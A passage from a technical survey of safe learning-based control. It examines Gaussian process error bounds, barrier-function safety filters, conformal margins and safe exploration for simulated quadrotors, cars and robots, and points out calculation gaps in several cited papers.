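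The probability of a large error also depends on how the controller chooses. Suppose a learner estimates the push on 20 roads from separate data, with the same standard deviation for each, and picks the road with the smallest estimate. If the true push is the same on all of them, the estimate for the chosen road is too low by more than two standard deviations with probability 37%, compared with 2.3% for a road chosen in advance. A Gaussian process whose prior matches reality would correct for this by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but how well it does so depends on how accurate the prior is.

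Wang and colleagues check the barrier condition on a grid of states and add an allowance for how much h and its derivative can change between grid points. The allowance is sound, but the proof applies the pointwise probability to all grid points together. The probability that the error bound holds at every point of a 10,000-point grid can be much lower, as it can at every step of a 10,000-step run. Each component of the residual also has its own margin, so with twelve independent components and k = 2, the probability that all twelve lie within their margins at a single state is 57%.

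### Dividing the risk among the steps

The most direct fix is to give each step a small share of the total risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) does this for a learner with a backup policy. At each step, a Gaussian process predicts where the backup policy would take the system. The learner's action is used only if the predicted region avoids unsafe states and ends in a set already known to be invariant. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, each step may carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the probability of staying safe for a 1,000-step episode is guaranteed to be at least 90%. For runs without a fixed end, the risk allowed at each step can shrink with the inverse square of time, which keeps the total finite.

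The robot never fell in the final evaluation, but the shield overrode the learner at every step, so the result mainly reflects the backup policy. The guarantee also assumes a well-calibrated Gaussian process, and in other tasks violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate. Goodall also uses the one-dimensional normal quantile, 3.7 standard deviations, as the radius of an ellipsoid in an 11-dimensional state space, where it contains about 76% of a normal distribution, not 99.99%. The quantile is correct for a single flat limit, such as a maximum height, but the risk adds up over several limits and over the 100 predicted steps.

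### Bounds that hold at every state

A uniform bound makes counting steps unnecessary, because if the residual lies within the margin everywhere, the machine cannot reach a state where the margin is too small, however long it runs. This holds for a machine without random disturbances, where the only randomness is the noise in the data. Jagtap and colleagues use this approach with a model they no longer update.

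Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved a bound of this type for finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy samples. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, made it much tighter. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tighter version to systems with several state variables. For a single residual, the bound is as follows.

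Let d be a fixed function whose norm under a known kernel is at most B. Let every measurement carry independent normal noise of known variance σₙ², and let m_t and σ_t be the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation after t measurements. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|d(x) − m_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for every state x and every t,
where β_t = B + √(2(Γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The norm measures how large and how uneven a function is, relative to the kernel. A bump with the kernel's shape and height c has norm |c|. Γ_t is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²) over all ways of placing t measurements. It measures how much t well-placed measurements can reveal about the residual. For the bell-shaped kernel it grows only as a power of ln t, so β_t rises slowly as data arrive.

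Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid the norm. They assume that the residual is a random draw from the Gaussian process's own prior and that its steepness has a known limit L, called a Lipschitz constant. Their proof covers the region with M balls of radius τ, applies the union bound to the M centres, and uses the steepness limits to fill the space between them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every x is then at most

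√(2 ln(M/δ)) σ(x) + (L_m + L)τ + √(2 ln(M/δ)) ω(τ),

where L_m limits the steepness of the predicted mean and ω(τ) limits the change in the standard deviation over a distance τ. This is the step missing from the grid argument of Wang and colleagues. It holds for one fixed data set, so a controller that keeps learning has to divide δ among its updates.

The bounds differ enormously in size. Take 100 m of road, 200 acceleration readings with a noise of 0.1 m/s², a typical residual of 1 m/s² and a bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 10 m. For a probability of 95%, the formulas give roughly these multipliers:

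| What the 95% covers | Assumption about the residual | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One state chosen in advance | Drawn from the prior | 2 |
| 200 states chosen in advance | Drawn from the prior | 3.7 |
| All states, fixed data | Drawn from the prior, limited steepness | 7.6 |
| All states and times, 2017 formula | Norm at most B | B + 9.6 |
| All states and times, 2009 formula | Norm at most B | More than 2,500 |

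The 7.6 in the third row comes with an extra 0.01 m/s² for the space between the centres. That term is this small only if τ is less than a billionth of a metre. Nobody has to build such a fine grid, because M enters the formula only through its logarithm.

Suppose the pushed car is moving at 10 m/s and the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s². Raising k from 2 to 7.6 increases the worst-case stopping distance from 11.6 m to 15.7 m. The 2017 formula with B = 1 gives a distance of 19.4 m. The 2009 formula would require a margin of over 500 m/s², which no brakes can supply.

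Jagtap and colleagues cite a bound in the 2009 form for their jet engine. With their data and stated probability, the bound multiplies the standard deviation by more than 400, even if the information gain is only 1. But the error bound they checked by simulation is 1.4 times the largest standard deviation. They assume only that the norm is finite, although the formula requires its value.

### When the kernel or the norm is wrong

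The missing pull on the sloping road is the same everywhere. Even this simple residual has an infinite norm under the bell-shaped kernel, so no choice of B is large enough. The same is true of every polynomial. A bell-shaped hump 1 m/s² high has norm 1 if its length scale matches the kernel's 10 m, but the norm is 1.1 at 8 m and infinite at 7 m. Functions with a finite norm can approximate any of these infinite-norm functions as closely as one likes, so the practical harm may be small, but the theorem no longer applies. A designer who anticipates the constant pull can solve the problem for the sloping road by adding a constant to the kernel. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives bounds that can be computed explicitly, including versions that tolerate some mismatch between the model and reality.

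A poorly chosen kernel can make the stated probability much too high. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) simulated a system whose nominal model lacked a term equal to the square of the velocity. With the bell-shaped kernel, intervals meant to contain 95% of the test values contained only 34%. A kernel for rougher functions raised this to 74.5%, and a quadratic kernel, which matches the missing term, raised it to 100%. The bell-shaped kernel's predictions explained 91% of the variance, a good result by the usual measure, but their typical error was about five times the average standard deviation. Doubling or tripling that standard deviation would therefore not have given a safe margin.

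Even with a suitable kernel, someone has to supply B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller by experiment and try only settings that a Gaussian process bound marks as safe. It concludes that engineers cannot at present derive B from reasonable prior knowledge in practical cases. If B is too small, the algorithm can easily violate the safety constraints. If B is very large, the algorithm may be unable to certify any new setting, and exploration stops. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for control engineering. Barrier filters that use the norm-based bound also need B, so they have the same problem.

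One answer is to estimate the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. The norm of the fitted function tends to be too low, so *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves safety for the whole algorithm, not only for the estimate. A finite set of measurements cannot rule out a sharp bump between two measured states, so such a proof must assume that the unmeasured parts of the function resemble the measured ones.

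Another answer is to replace the norm with a limit on steepness. For a car this limit has a physical meaning, since an engineer can survey how quickly the slope of a road changes. Lederer and colleagues note that simplified physical models often supply such limits, and they also derive one from the kernel. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that estimating the steepness of an unknown function is about as hard as estimating its norm. This objection is strongest when the residual has no physical explanation. Lederer and colleagues also assume that the residual is a draw from the prior. The 95% therefore describes an imagined population of machines whose residuals are drawn that way, and the actual machine may not belong to it.

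### Sampling possible machines

A margin built from the worst error at every state can be needlessly strict because it allows the residual to jump from one edge of the band to the other between neighbouring states, which a smooth function cannot do. Vignola and colleagues instead draw complete functions from the Gaussian process, each representing a possible version of the machine. They simulate the policy on each one and accept it only if it always meets a tightened safety constraint.

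This is safe if at least one sample lies close to the true dynamics. To make that happen with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples M must satisfy

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(½B² + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables and e^(−φ) is the chance that a random function from the prior stays within the desired distance of zero. Suppose that chance is 5%, B is 1 and δ is 0.05. One state variable then needs about 100 samples, and four need 3.6 million. With B = 3, four variables need about 32 trillion.

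Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large and find that far fewer are enough in practice, including on a real robot. However, the high-probability guarantee applies only with the full number. The method also requires a known kernel, a known B and an initial policy that is safe for every plausible machine. It limits the expected total cost of an episode, so it permits occasional violations that forward invariance would exclude.

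### Margins measured from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Zhou and colleagues use in an adaptive form, sets the margin without a kernel or a norm. In the basic version, the margin is a high quantile of the model's errors on data it was not trained on. With 99 such errors, the 95th smallest is at least as large as a new error with probability at least 95%. This assumes only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old errors and the new one is equally likely.

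A learning controller breaks this assumption because each change to its policy takes it to new states and inputs. Limiting the total risk over a 200-step run to 5% with a union bound requires a margin that fails at most once in 4,000 steps, and the method needs at least 3,999 recorded errors to provide one.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) measures how badly such a margin can fail. Its filter uses a Koopman model instead of a Gaussian process. The model extends the state with bell-shaped functions of it and fits a linear rule that predicts the next extended state from the current one and the input. The model gives no standard deviation, so the margin is the 95% quantile of its errors on held-out data. The data came from an already trained policy with a little random noise added to its inputs.

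On new episodes of the original policy, the margin covered the error on 94 to 96% of steps. For policies that reinforcement learning produced afterwards, median coverage across the four simulated quadrotor tasks ranged from 31% to 80%, and for one policy it was 3%. Coverage tended to be lower for policies whose inputs differed more from the original policy's inputs in the same states.

The cause was weak excitation, which means that the inputs in the data hardly varied except as a consequence of the state. For example, if a driver always brakes at 0.3 times the car's speed, two models fit the data perfectly. In one, the brakes slow the car. In the other, drag slows it and the brakes do nothing. The drag model wrongly predicts that a driver coasting at 10 m/s will decelerate at 3 m/s². In the quadrotor data, only about 3% of the variation in the inputs was independent of the state. The fitted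 effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by 37%, 352%, 92% and −238%, so one motor appeared to push in the wrong direction.

Kushwaha and Biron then tested remedies:

- They added much stronger random noise to the inputs during data collection, with a standard deviation of 0.3 where the original had 0.02 to 0.05. Together with better handling of angles and a split of the data by episode, this raised median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. The worst single policy still had only 18%.
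- They kept the bad model and recomputed the margin from a new policy's own errors. This restored coverage, but the margins grew 5 to 13 times. In one case the margin exceeded the largest correction the motors could make in a single step.
- They fitted the model to the new policy's own data, and coverage on held-out data from that policy was 96%.

With stronger noise, median coverage was 64% and 53% on two simulated walking and running robots, probably because the model describes the contact between feet and ground poorly.

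The same two causes apply to Gaussian processes, although these percentages do not. Any margin calibrated on one policy can fail on another, including a Gaussian process's standard deviation rescaled on held-out data, as Tonini and colleagues propose. No regression method can separate the effect of the brakes from that of drag if the data never vary them separately. With a suitable kernel, a Gaussian process that includes the input, like that of Castañeda and colleagues, would at least have a large uncertainty for untried inputs, whereas one fitted over states alone would not.

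Low coverage is not always dangerous. Kushwaha and Biron prove that an error larger than the margin breaks the barrier condition only if the chosen input leaves too little room to spare. Their quadrotors had that little room on at most 3% of steps, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1%. The running robot had that little room on 99% of steps, and the condition failed on 4.8% even with 95% coverage.

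### Testing the finished controller

The filter's margin affects the policy's behaviour, which in turn determines how large the margin needs to be. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this circularity by freezing the policy and the filter and testing them together on new episodes. Before the test, the designer fixes an acceptable risk α per episode, a confidence level 1 − δ, the number of episodes and a list of margins, usually ordered from large to small. An episode counts as unsafe if any step violates a constraint that the filter is meant to enforce.

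Suppose α and δ are both 5%. A margin passes if at most 4 of 200 episodes, or 8 of 300, are unsafe, because a controller with a risk above 5% would have so few unsafe episodes less than 5% of the time. The procedure tests margins down the list until one fails, then certifies the last one that passed. Trying several margins does not increase the chance of a false certificate, because the procedure can certify a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof does not require the model to be accurate.

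Of 80 trained policies, 68 received a certificate, and in 200 further episodes each, none was unsafe more than 4% of the time. For one of the two learning algorithms, all the quadrotor policies passed with no margin, which is consistent with how far they stayed from the limits. The walking robot needed two to four times the margin it had at the end of training. Its average reward fell from 2,546 to 318 because it stayed below its speed limit largely by moving slowly. On the cart-and-pole tasks, the largest margin made the constraints impossible to satisfy together, so the first test failed and the procedure stopped. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a new list of margins and repeated the test with fresh episodes, which doubles the permitted chance of a false certificate to 10%.

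The certificate covers one frozen controller under the distribution of starting states and the dynamics used in the test. It does not cover training, and any later update to the policy or the margin voids it. In a separate test, a quadrotor 5% heavier than expected broke its height limit in every three-dimensional episode, even though the filter used the exact nominal physics. Kushwaha and Biron could certify 19 of 20 quadrotor policies for a random mixture of disturbances that included the extra weight. With the certified margins, up to 16% of the episodes with the extra weight were still unsafe, because the certificate limits only the average risk over the mixture.

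All of these tests took place in simulation, where an unsafe episode causes no physical harm. The number of episodes needed rises steeply as the acceptable risk falls. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5% takes at least 59 episodes without a violation, and showing that it is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

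## Enlarging the certified region by safe exploration

As in the pushed-car example, more data shrink the margin and so enlarge the certified set. But the car can collect data only where it can drive safely, and the most useful readings are often at the edge of that region. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with a simulated quadrotor that repeatedly flies to the least-known state in its certified set, takes a measurement and recomputes the set.

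The loop draws on three earlier papers. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama et al., 2014) used a Gaussian process to bound an unknown disturbance, then solved a partial differential equation on a grid to find the largest set in which a controller can keep the system despite that disturbance. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi et al., 2016) started from a fixed controller with a known Lyapunov function and enlarged a level set of that function using data collected inside the set. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta et al., 2017) also let the controller change, and trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall.

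### Why a barrier can certify more than a Lyapunov function

Wang and colleagues replace the Lyapunov function with a barrier function because it can certify a larger region. Their example is a two-variable system without an input:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + 0.8x₂²,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁²x₂.

The system can rest at the origin. For each kind of function, a solver found the best polynomial of degree two:

V = 1.343x₁² + 0.5155x₁x₂ + 1.152x₂²,
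h = 1 − 0.4254x₁ − 0.3248x₂ − 0.8616x₁² − 0.2846x₁x₂ − 0.7549x₂².

The ellipse V ≤ 1 has an area of 2.58, and the ellipse h ≥ 0 has an area of 4.25. The barrier ellipse is larger partly because its centre can move away from the origin, in this case to (−0.22, −0.17). A quadratic Lyapunov function must have its minimum at the origin, so all its ellipses are centred there.

V must also decrease at every state in its region except the origin. It increases at (0.8, −0.8), so no level set of V that contains this state passes the test. The barrier condition does not require this decrease, and the barrier ellipse contains the state.

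However, the barrier function does not guarantee that the system will settle at the origin. The comparison also uses only polynomials of degree two, and a Lyapunov function of higher degree could certify more than 2.58.

### The search for the largest region

Let q(x) be the amount by which the best admissible input beats the tightened barrier condition at state x:

q(x) = max over u of [∂h/∂x·(f + gu + m)] − k|∂h/∂x|σ + γh.

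Ideally, the loop would find the function h that maximises the volume of the set {h ≥ 0}, subject to q(x) ≥ 0 at every state x in that set. The solution respects the actuators' limits because the maximum in q(x) is taken only over inputs they can deliver. The pushed car lacked this check, and its old barrier function required more braking than the car had.

No computer can solve this problem as it stands, because the unknown h is a whole function that must satisfy an inequality at each of infinitely many states, and those states depend on h itself. The problem is also non-convex, so even a simplified search may stop at a region that is not the largest.

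Wang and colleagues first restrict h to the form 1 − zᵀPz, where z is a list of products of the state variables and P is a positive semidefinite matrix of coefficients. Minimising the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, does not generally maximise the volume, although they describe the two as equivalent. With two state variables, a diagonal P with entries 1 and 1 gives an area of 3.1, while one with entries 1.9 and 0.1 gives 7.2, and both have trace 2. The determinant of P would give the right ranking here. A simpler option is to fix the shape using the nominal model and only scale it. In their quadrotor test only one coefficient is free, so minimising it does maximise the volume.

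### Checking every state with a finite grid

The second simplification replaces infinitely many inequalities with a finite number. Suppose q can change by at most L per unit of distance. If q is 2 at some state and L is 4 per metre, q cannot reach zero within half a metre of that state, so one calculation covers the whole neighbourhood. On a grid where every state lies within τ/2 of a grid point, it is enough to check that q ≥ Lτ at the grid points. (Half of that would do, since q can drop by at most Lτ/2 on the way to the nearest grid point.)

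The argument comes from the 2016 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues, who apply it to the rate at which a Lyapunov function decreases. Both cases require a known L, which Wang and colleagues derive from limits on how fast h and dh/dt change. For the filter to have a solution between grid points, L must also account for how fast the predicted mean and standard deviation change, because both appear in q.

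A state with a large q covers a large neighbourhood, so samples can be further apart there. Suppose, for example, that q rises by 2 per metre along a 2 m line of states, from 0.1 at each end to 2.1 in the middle, and that L is 4 per metre. A sample at either end covers only 2.5 cm on each side, so a uniform grid needs a spacing of 5 cm everywhere, or 40 points. Adaptive sampling covers just over half the line with one sample in the middle and the rest with three more towards each end, for a total of seven.

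This check cannot succeed at some states. When the car stands still against the wall, h and dh/dt are both zero whatever the driver does, so q is zero. At a grid point within τ/2 of that state, q is at most Lτ/2, but the check requires Lτ. Adaptive sampling would place points ever closer together near the state without ever covering it. The set in the quadrotor test has the same problem wherever the quadrotor hovers at the edge of its permitted space. The parked car can be proved safe directly, since it stays where it is while its brakes are on.

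A more general remedy is to tilt the set by adding a term proportional to the product of position and velocity, so that a quadrotor at its lowest permitted height must already be rising. The form 1 − zᵀPz allows such a term, but the test leaves it out. Berkenkamp and colleagues face a similar difficulty at the goal, where a Lyapunov function stops decreasing. They avoid it in their proofs by assuming that a small region around the goal is safe.

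### The exploration loop

The loop starts from a region that the designer already trusts. In each round, the algorithm finds the state in the certified set where the Gaussian process's prediction has the largest standard deviation. The GoTo controller computes inputs to take the quadrotor there, and the safety filter corrects them using the tightened barrier condition. The algorithm then updates the Gaussian process with the measurement taken at that state and searches again for a larger certified region. The loop ends when a round adds less volume than a chosen tolerance.

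This stopping rule can end the search too early. The size of the set depends on the states where q is closest to zero, but each new measurement is taken where the model is least certain. A round can therefore improve the model without enlarging the set, even when a few more rounds would have enlarged it. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a stronger result for a variant of their 2016 algorithm that keeps measuring until the uncertainty throughout the certified set is below a chosen tolerance, and only then concludes that the set has stopped growing. After a finite number of experiments, this variant has certified at least as much as an algorithm given the dynamics to within that tolerance could have certified from the same start. However, the number of experiments that the theorem shows to be sufficient grows with the number of grid points.

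Vignola and colleagues build the stopping rule into the optimisation. Each new policy must be safe on every sampled model and must also visit states with at least a minimum total uncertainty. When no policy meets both requirements, the search ends because there is little left to learn safely. However, the method can only reach policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous chain of safe policies, so it misses any better policy that is separated from these by unsafe ones. A barrier region that grows from a single starting set can have the same limitation.

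### Updating the model in flight

A quadrotor that learns while flying cannot wait for a new matrix inversion after every reading. Wang and colleagues therefore store the inverse W = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ and update it. Let k* hold the kernel values between the old and the new points, and c those among the new points. The calculation needs the inverse of only one small matrix,

S = c + σₙ²I − k*ᵀWk*.

The new inverse then consists of the blocks W + Wk*S⁻¹k*ᵀW, −Wk*S⁻¹ and S⁻¹. For a single new reading, S is the scalar variance that the model predicts for it, including noise. A similar formula removes old points. If A, B and C are the blocks of the stored inverse, with C belonging to the points to be removed, the inverse for the remaining points is A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ.

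In the first simulation, the quadrotor followed a set path, and Wang and colleagues pushed it into states it had not yet explored. Six Gaussian processes estimated the errors in its three accelerations and three angular rates. The model held 300 data points, and at each step it replaced the point least similar to the current state with the most relevant new one. Predictions always took less than 20 milliseconds. The quadrotor followed its path much more closely than without learning. Leaving position out of the model's inputs improved its predictions in unfamiliar places, because the missing forces did not depend on position.

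Keeping only the data near the current state works for following a path, but a certificate requires accurate predictions throughout the set. Deleting a reading far from the current state raises the standard deviation near that reading, and the tightened condition may then fail at states that the loop had already certified.

### How much the quadrotor gained

Both simulations used a quadrotor that weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed, in a constant wind that added 0.1g. Its rotors could push upwards with at most 1.8 times the assumed weight and could not push down. In the second simulation it flew up and down inside an ellipsoid 1.2 m tall and 0.8 m wide. On the vertical line through the centre, with no sideways motion, the barrier function is

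h = 1 − s²/0.36 − μv²,

where s is the distance from the centre, v is the vertical speed, and μ is the coefficient to be learned. A smaller μ permits faster flight. At the centre, the highest speed allowed is 1/√μ.

Learning reduced μ from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the permitted speed at the centre from 0.40 to 1.29 m/s. The certified area in the plane of height and speed more than tripled. According to Wang and colleagues, the quadrotor never left the certified region while learning.

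The thrust limit determines how much further μ could have been lowered. On the edge of the certified set, a sinking quadrotor must accelerate upwards at s/(0.36μ) to stay inside. This requirement is greatest at the bottom, where s is 0.6 m, and it rose from 0.26 m/s² for the initial set to 2.78 m/s² for the final one. If the thrust limit refers to the assumed mass, the heavier quadrotor can accelerate upwards at no more than 0.4g/1.4, or 2.80 m/s². In that case, the final set requires almost all the available thrust, leaving very little for the margins that the Gaussian process and the grid need. The paper gives no values for k, the Lipschitz constants or the grid spacing in this test, so the size of these margins is unknown.

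At this point the shape of the set limits speed more than the uncertainty does. A quadrotor that brakes at 2.80 m/s² can stop within 0.6 m from 1.83 m/s, but the ellipse allows only 1.29 m/s. A climbing quadrotor can stop within the same distance from 3.4 m/s, because gravity alone slows it at 9.8 m/s², but the ellipse imposes the same speed limit upward and downward. A more flexible barrier function could recover this lost speed, which more data cannot do.

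The adaptive sampling also placed many more points at downward speeds than at upward ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lack of reverse thrust caused this. The small reserve of upward thrust seems a better explanation, because upward thrust stops a descent.

### The error that depends on thrust

The Gaussian processes in this test predict the residual from the state alone, but extra weight causes an error that depends on the thrust. With the rotors off there is no error, because a heavy quadrotor falls as fast as a light one. The model overestimates the upward acceleration by 0.4g, or 3.9 m/s², in a hover and by 5.0 m/s² at full thrust. All three cases can occur at the same height, speed and angle.

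If all the data come from hovering, the learned correction is 3.9 m/s² at every thrust, and the model predicts that full thrust produces 3.9 m/s² of upward acceleration, when the true figure is 2.8. A search based on this model could reduce μ to 0.43 and permit 1.53 m/s at the centre. Near the bottom of that set, the quadrotor would sink through the edge even at full thrust. The standard deviation would not reveal this error, because the model has plenty of data at these heights and speeds. The published value of μ is within the true limit, but the method does not ensure this.

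Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) modeled the residual as a function of state and input. Castañeda and colleagues later added the control-affine kernel, which keeps the filter convex. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of kernel and needs no nominal model.

Their controller performs its task behind a safety filter and explores only when the filter is about to run out of solutions, rather than following a planned tour of uncertain states. It then applies the input that, given the model's uncertainty, might raise h the fastest. After one short interval it measures the effect, updates the model and checks the filter again. A driver who does not know which pedal is the brake could do the same while still far from a wall, pressing the pedal that might slow the car most and trying another if it does not. Castañeda and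 colleagues instead choose the best-understood safe direction, which requires some initial knowledge of how the input affects h.

Capone and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the filter has a solution again before the system reaches the boundary. Because the state changes at a limited rate, there is time for a certain number of measurements, each of which reduces the uncertainty. The measurements must be frequent enough, although the printed theorem states this condition with the inequality reversed. In simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, the method kept the system safe without any initial data.

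The designer must still supply a barrier function that is valid for the real machine, a bound on the norm of the dynamics, and a limit on how fast the state can change. At every state, some admissible input must also satisfy the barrier condition with a fixed margin. No such input exists for a car standing against the wall or a quadrotor hovering at the edge of an untilted ellipse. If the dynamics are completely unknown, it is hard to see how the designer could find a valid barrier function.

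### A safe place to start and a way to the next state

Every method in this section that learns a region starts with one already known to be safe. The quadrotor's first set needed so little thrust that it would have been valid for any weight up to 1.75 times the assumed one. A designer can often find such a cautious set for a hovering machine, but needs some prior knowledge of how wrong the model might be.

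Tonini and colleagues begin with a linear model that is accurate near one operating point and a controller that stabilises it. On a two-variable system, the certified set grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds without a violation. Nearly all of the growth came in the fourth round, when the model's typical error fell from 1.11 to 0.23. Over the next eight rounds the error fell by another factor of eight, but the set grew by less than 3%. In the first three rounds, intervals meant to contain 95% of the test values contained only 37%, so the absence of violations in those rounds is weak evidence that the certificate is valid. The set also shrank in four of the eleven updates, and Wang and colleagues' loop would have treated this as the end of growth.

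The assumption that the GoTo controller can reach the least certain state is stronger than it looks. Under the barrier condition, h never falls faster than exponentially, so a system that starts inside the set does not reach its edge in finite time. But the least certain state is often on the edge, far from all the data, and the filter would stop the quadrotor short of it. A measurement from nearby may be good enough, but the loop as written does not continue until the quadrotor arrives. Berkenkamp and colleagues made the same assumption in 2016 and noted that in practice the next state must be one the system can safely reach.

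Planning the whole route removes the need for a separate GoTo controller. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) predicts where a sequence of inputs could take the system and requires the system to end in a known safe set, so that a safe continuation always exists. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds a proof that exploration is complete to within a tolerance. The system carries out only plans that are safe for every model still consistent with the data, and takes measurements wherever the uncertainty along the way exceeds a threshold. Here too, the system starts in a known safe set, which the paper suggests finding by sampling possible models and computing a Lyapunov function that works for all of them.

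### More state variables and real machines

The grid limits how far the method can scale. With 50 points per axis, a grid over two state variables has 2,500 points, and a grid over six has 15.6 billion. The quadrotor's barrier function has six variables, but the test varied only height and vertical speed. Adaptive sampling reduces the number of points, but it still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computation needed to solve the partial differential equation that Akametalu and colleagues use also grows exponentially.

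Berkenkamp and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the check need not run in real time, since the machine can keep using the last certified controller until the next check finishes. Cao and Coogan, in *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability*, enclose the states the system might reach in boxes, which are quick to compute, and refine them as measurements arrive. A box is usually larger than the set it encloses, so some safe routes will look unsafe.

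Both papers by Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their theorems with a uniform error bound, but their pendulum experiments use two standard deviations because the proven multiplier is too conservative. The 2017 paper acknowledges that two standard deviations give confidence only for each state separately.

Wang and colleagues tested their loop only in simulation, as did Berkenkamp and colleagues in both papers. Akametalu and colleagues flew a real quadrotor, learning only about its vertical motion. Its assigned height path would have taken it through the floor and ceiling, so the safety controller had to step in. After the first flight, the Gaussian process produced a safe set that was too large. During the second flight, the computer compared the measured disturbance with the predicted range and shrank the set whenever the measurement neared the edge of that range. The vehicle stayed within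 its limits, and the set computed afterwards was between the first two in size.

In another experiment, they set the quadrotor's initial disturbance bound to a tenth of its earlier value. Under the standard method, which relied on this bound, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the comparison switched on, it retreated to the safest known state and stayed there until it had a better model. The loop of Wang and colleagues has no such comparison, so a badly wrong prediction does not widen its margin unless someone refits the kernel.

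Vignola and colleagues moved to hardware in 2026 with a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The controller ran 60 times a second and described the situation with 45 numbers, far too many for a grid. The researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and obtained the first safe policy from recordings of earlier drives. Over three repetitions, the car improved on that policy and kept its collision cost within the limit. A version that enforced the limit only on the average prediction had higher costs. The method does not give the car a certified region, because it limits only the expected cost.

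## Reinforcement learning behind a barrier filter

Vignola and colleagues' race car had recordings of earlier drives, so its first policy was already safe. A learner without recordings or a model doesn't start with a safe policy. Its designer can penalise crashes in the reward or limit their average cost, but the learner has to crash before either has any effect. Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods guarantee safety only approximately, and only after enough learning. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical machine that a crash could damage.

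Their 2019 paper places a barrier filter between the learner and the machine from the first step. The filter starts with a rough model, which a Gaussian process improves as data arrive. The filter works with any learning algorithm, and the paper tests it with two. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) runs the current policy, estimates which inputs did better than usual and shifts the policy towards them by a limited amount. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a second neural network to predict the total reward that follows an input, then adjusts the policy to raise that prediction.

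### Correcting each proposal

At every step the learner proposes an input u_RL, and the filter adds a correction c. With h(x) = pᵀx + q, the filter solves

minimise |c| + λε
subject to pᵀ(f + g(u_RL + c) + m) + q − k|p|ᵀσ ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε,
u_min ≤ u_RL + c ≤ u_max and ε ≥ 0.

Here f and g give the next state instead of the rate of change, while the Gaussian process's mean m and the margin k|p|ᵀσ work as before. One barrier function keeps the state on one side of a flat boundary, and several together enclose a region with flat sides. The filter must respect the actuator limits but can relax the barrier condition by adding slack. The penalty on slack, λ, is about 10¹², so the filter uses slack only when no action within the actuator limits satisfies the barrier condition.

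What does the machine still respect when the filter needs slack? Suppose the slack never exceeds ε. Then

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) − ε.

Adding ε/η to both sides gives

h(next) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(now) + ε/η),

because ε/η − ε equals (1 − η)ε/η. This is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε/η. The system therefore stays in the wider set h ≥ −ε/η.

For a pendulum that must not lean more than 1 radian (57°) to the right of upright, h = 1 − θ. With η = 0.5 and a slack of at most 0.1, the limit widens to h ≥ −0.2, or θ ≤ 1.2 rad. With η = 0.05, the same slack widens it to h ≥ −2, or θ ≤ 3 rad, which is almost upside down. A smaller η makes the filter more cautious inside the set, but it also lets small violations add up over more steps.

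The result holds only if the slack stays below ε throughout the widened set, including the states outside the original one.

### From compensating to guiding

In the simpler of the paper's two designs, the filter only adds a correction c to the policy's action u_RL, so the machine receives u_RL + c while the learning algorithm keeps updating the policy that produced u_RL. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall and approaching it at 10 m/s, where the filter from the first section requires 2.5 m/s² of braking. The car brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the learning algorithm receives the same reward, whether the policy's output is to coast or to accelerate at 3 m/s². The reward therefore doesn't favor either action, and the next policy may be just as unsafe.

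Cheng (2021) calls this problem policy gradient distortion in his doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*. The formula for updating the policy assumes that the policy chose the inputs. When a filter changes those inputs, the formula averages over the wrong inputs and states.

The second design, RL-CBF, adds every past correction to the policy. In the k-th round of learning the machine receives

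u_k = u_RL,k + (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(k−1)) + c_k,

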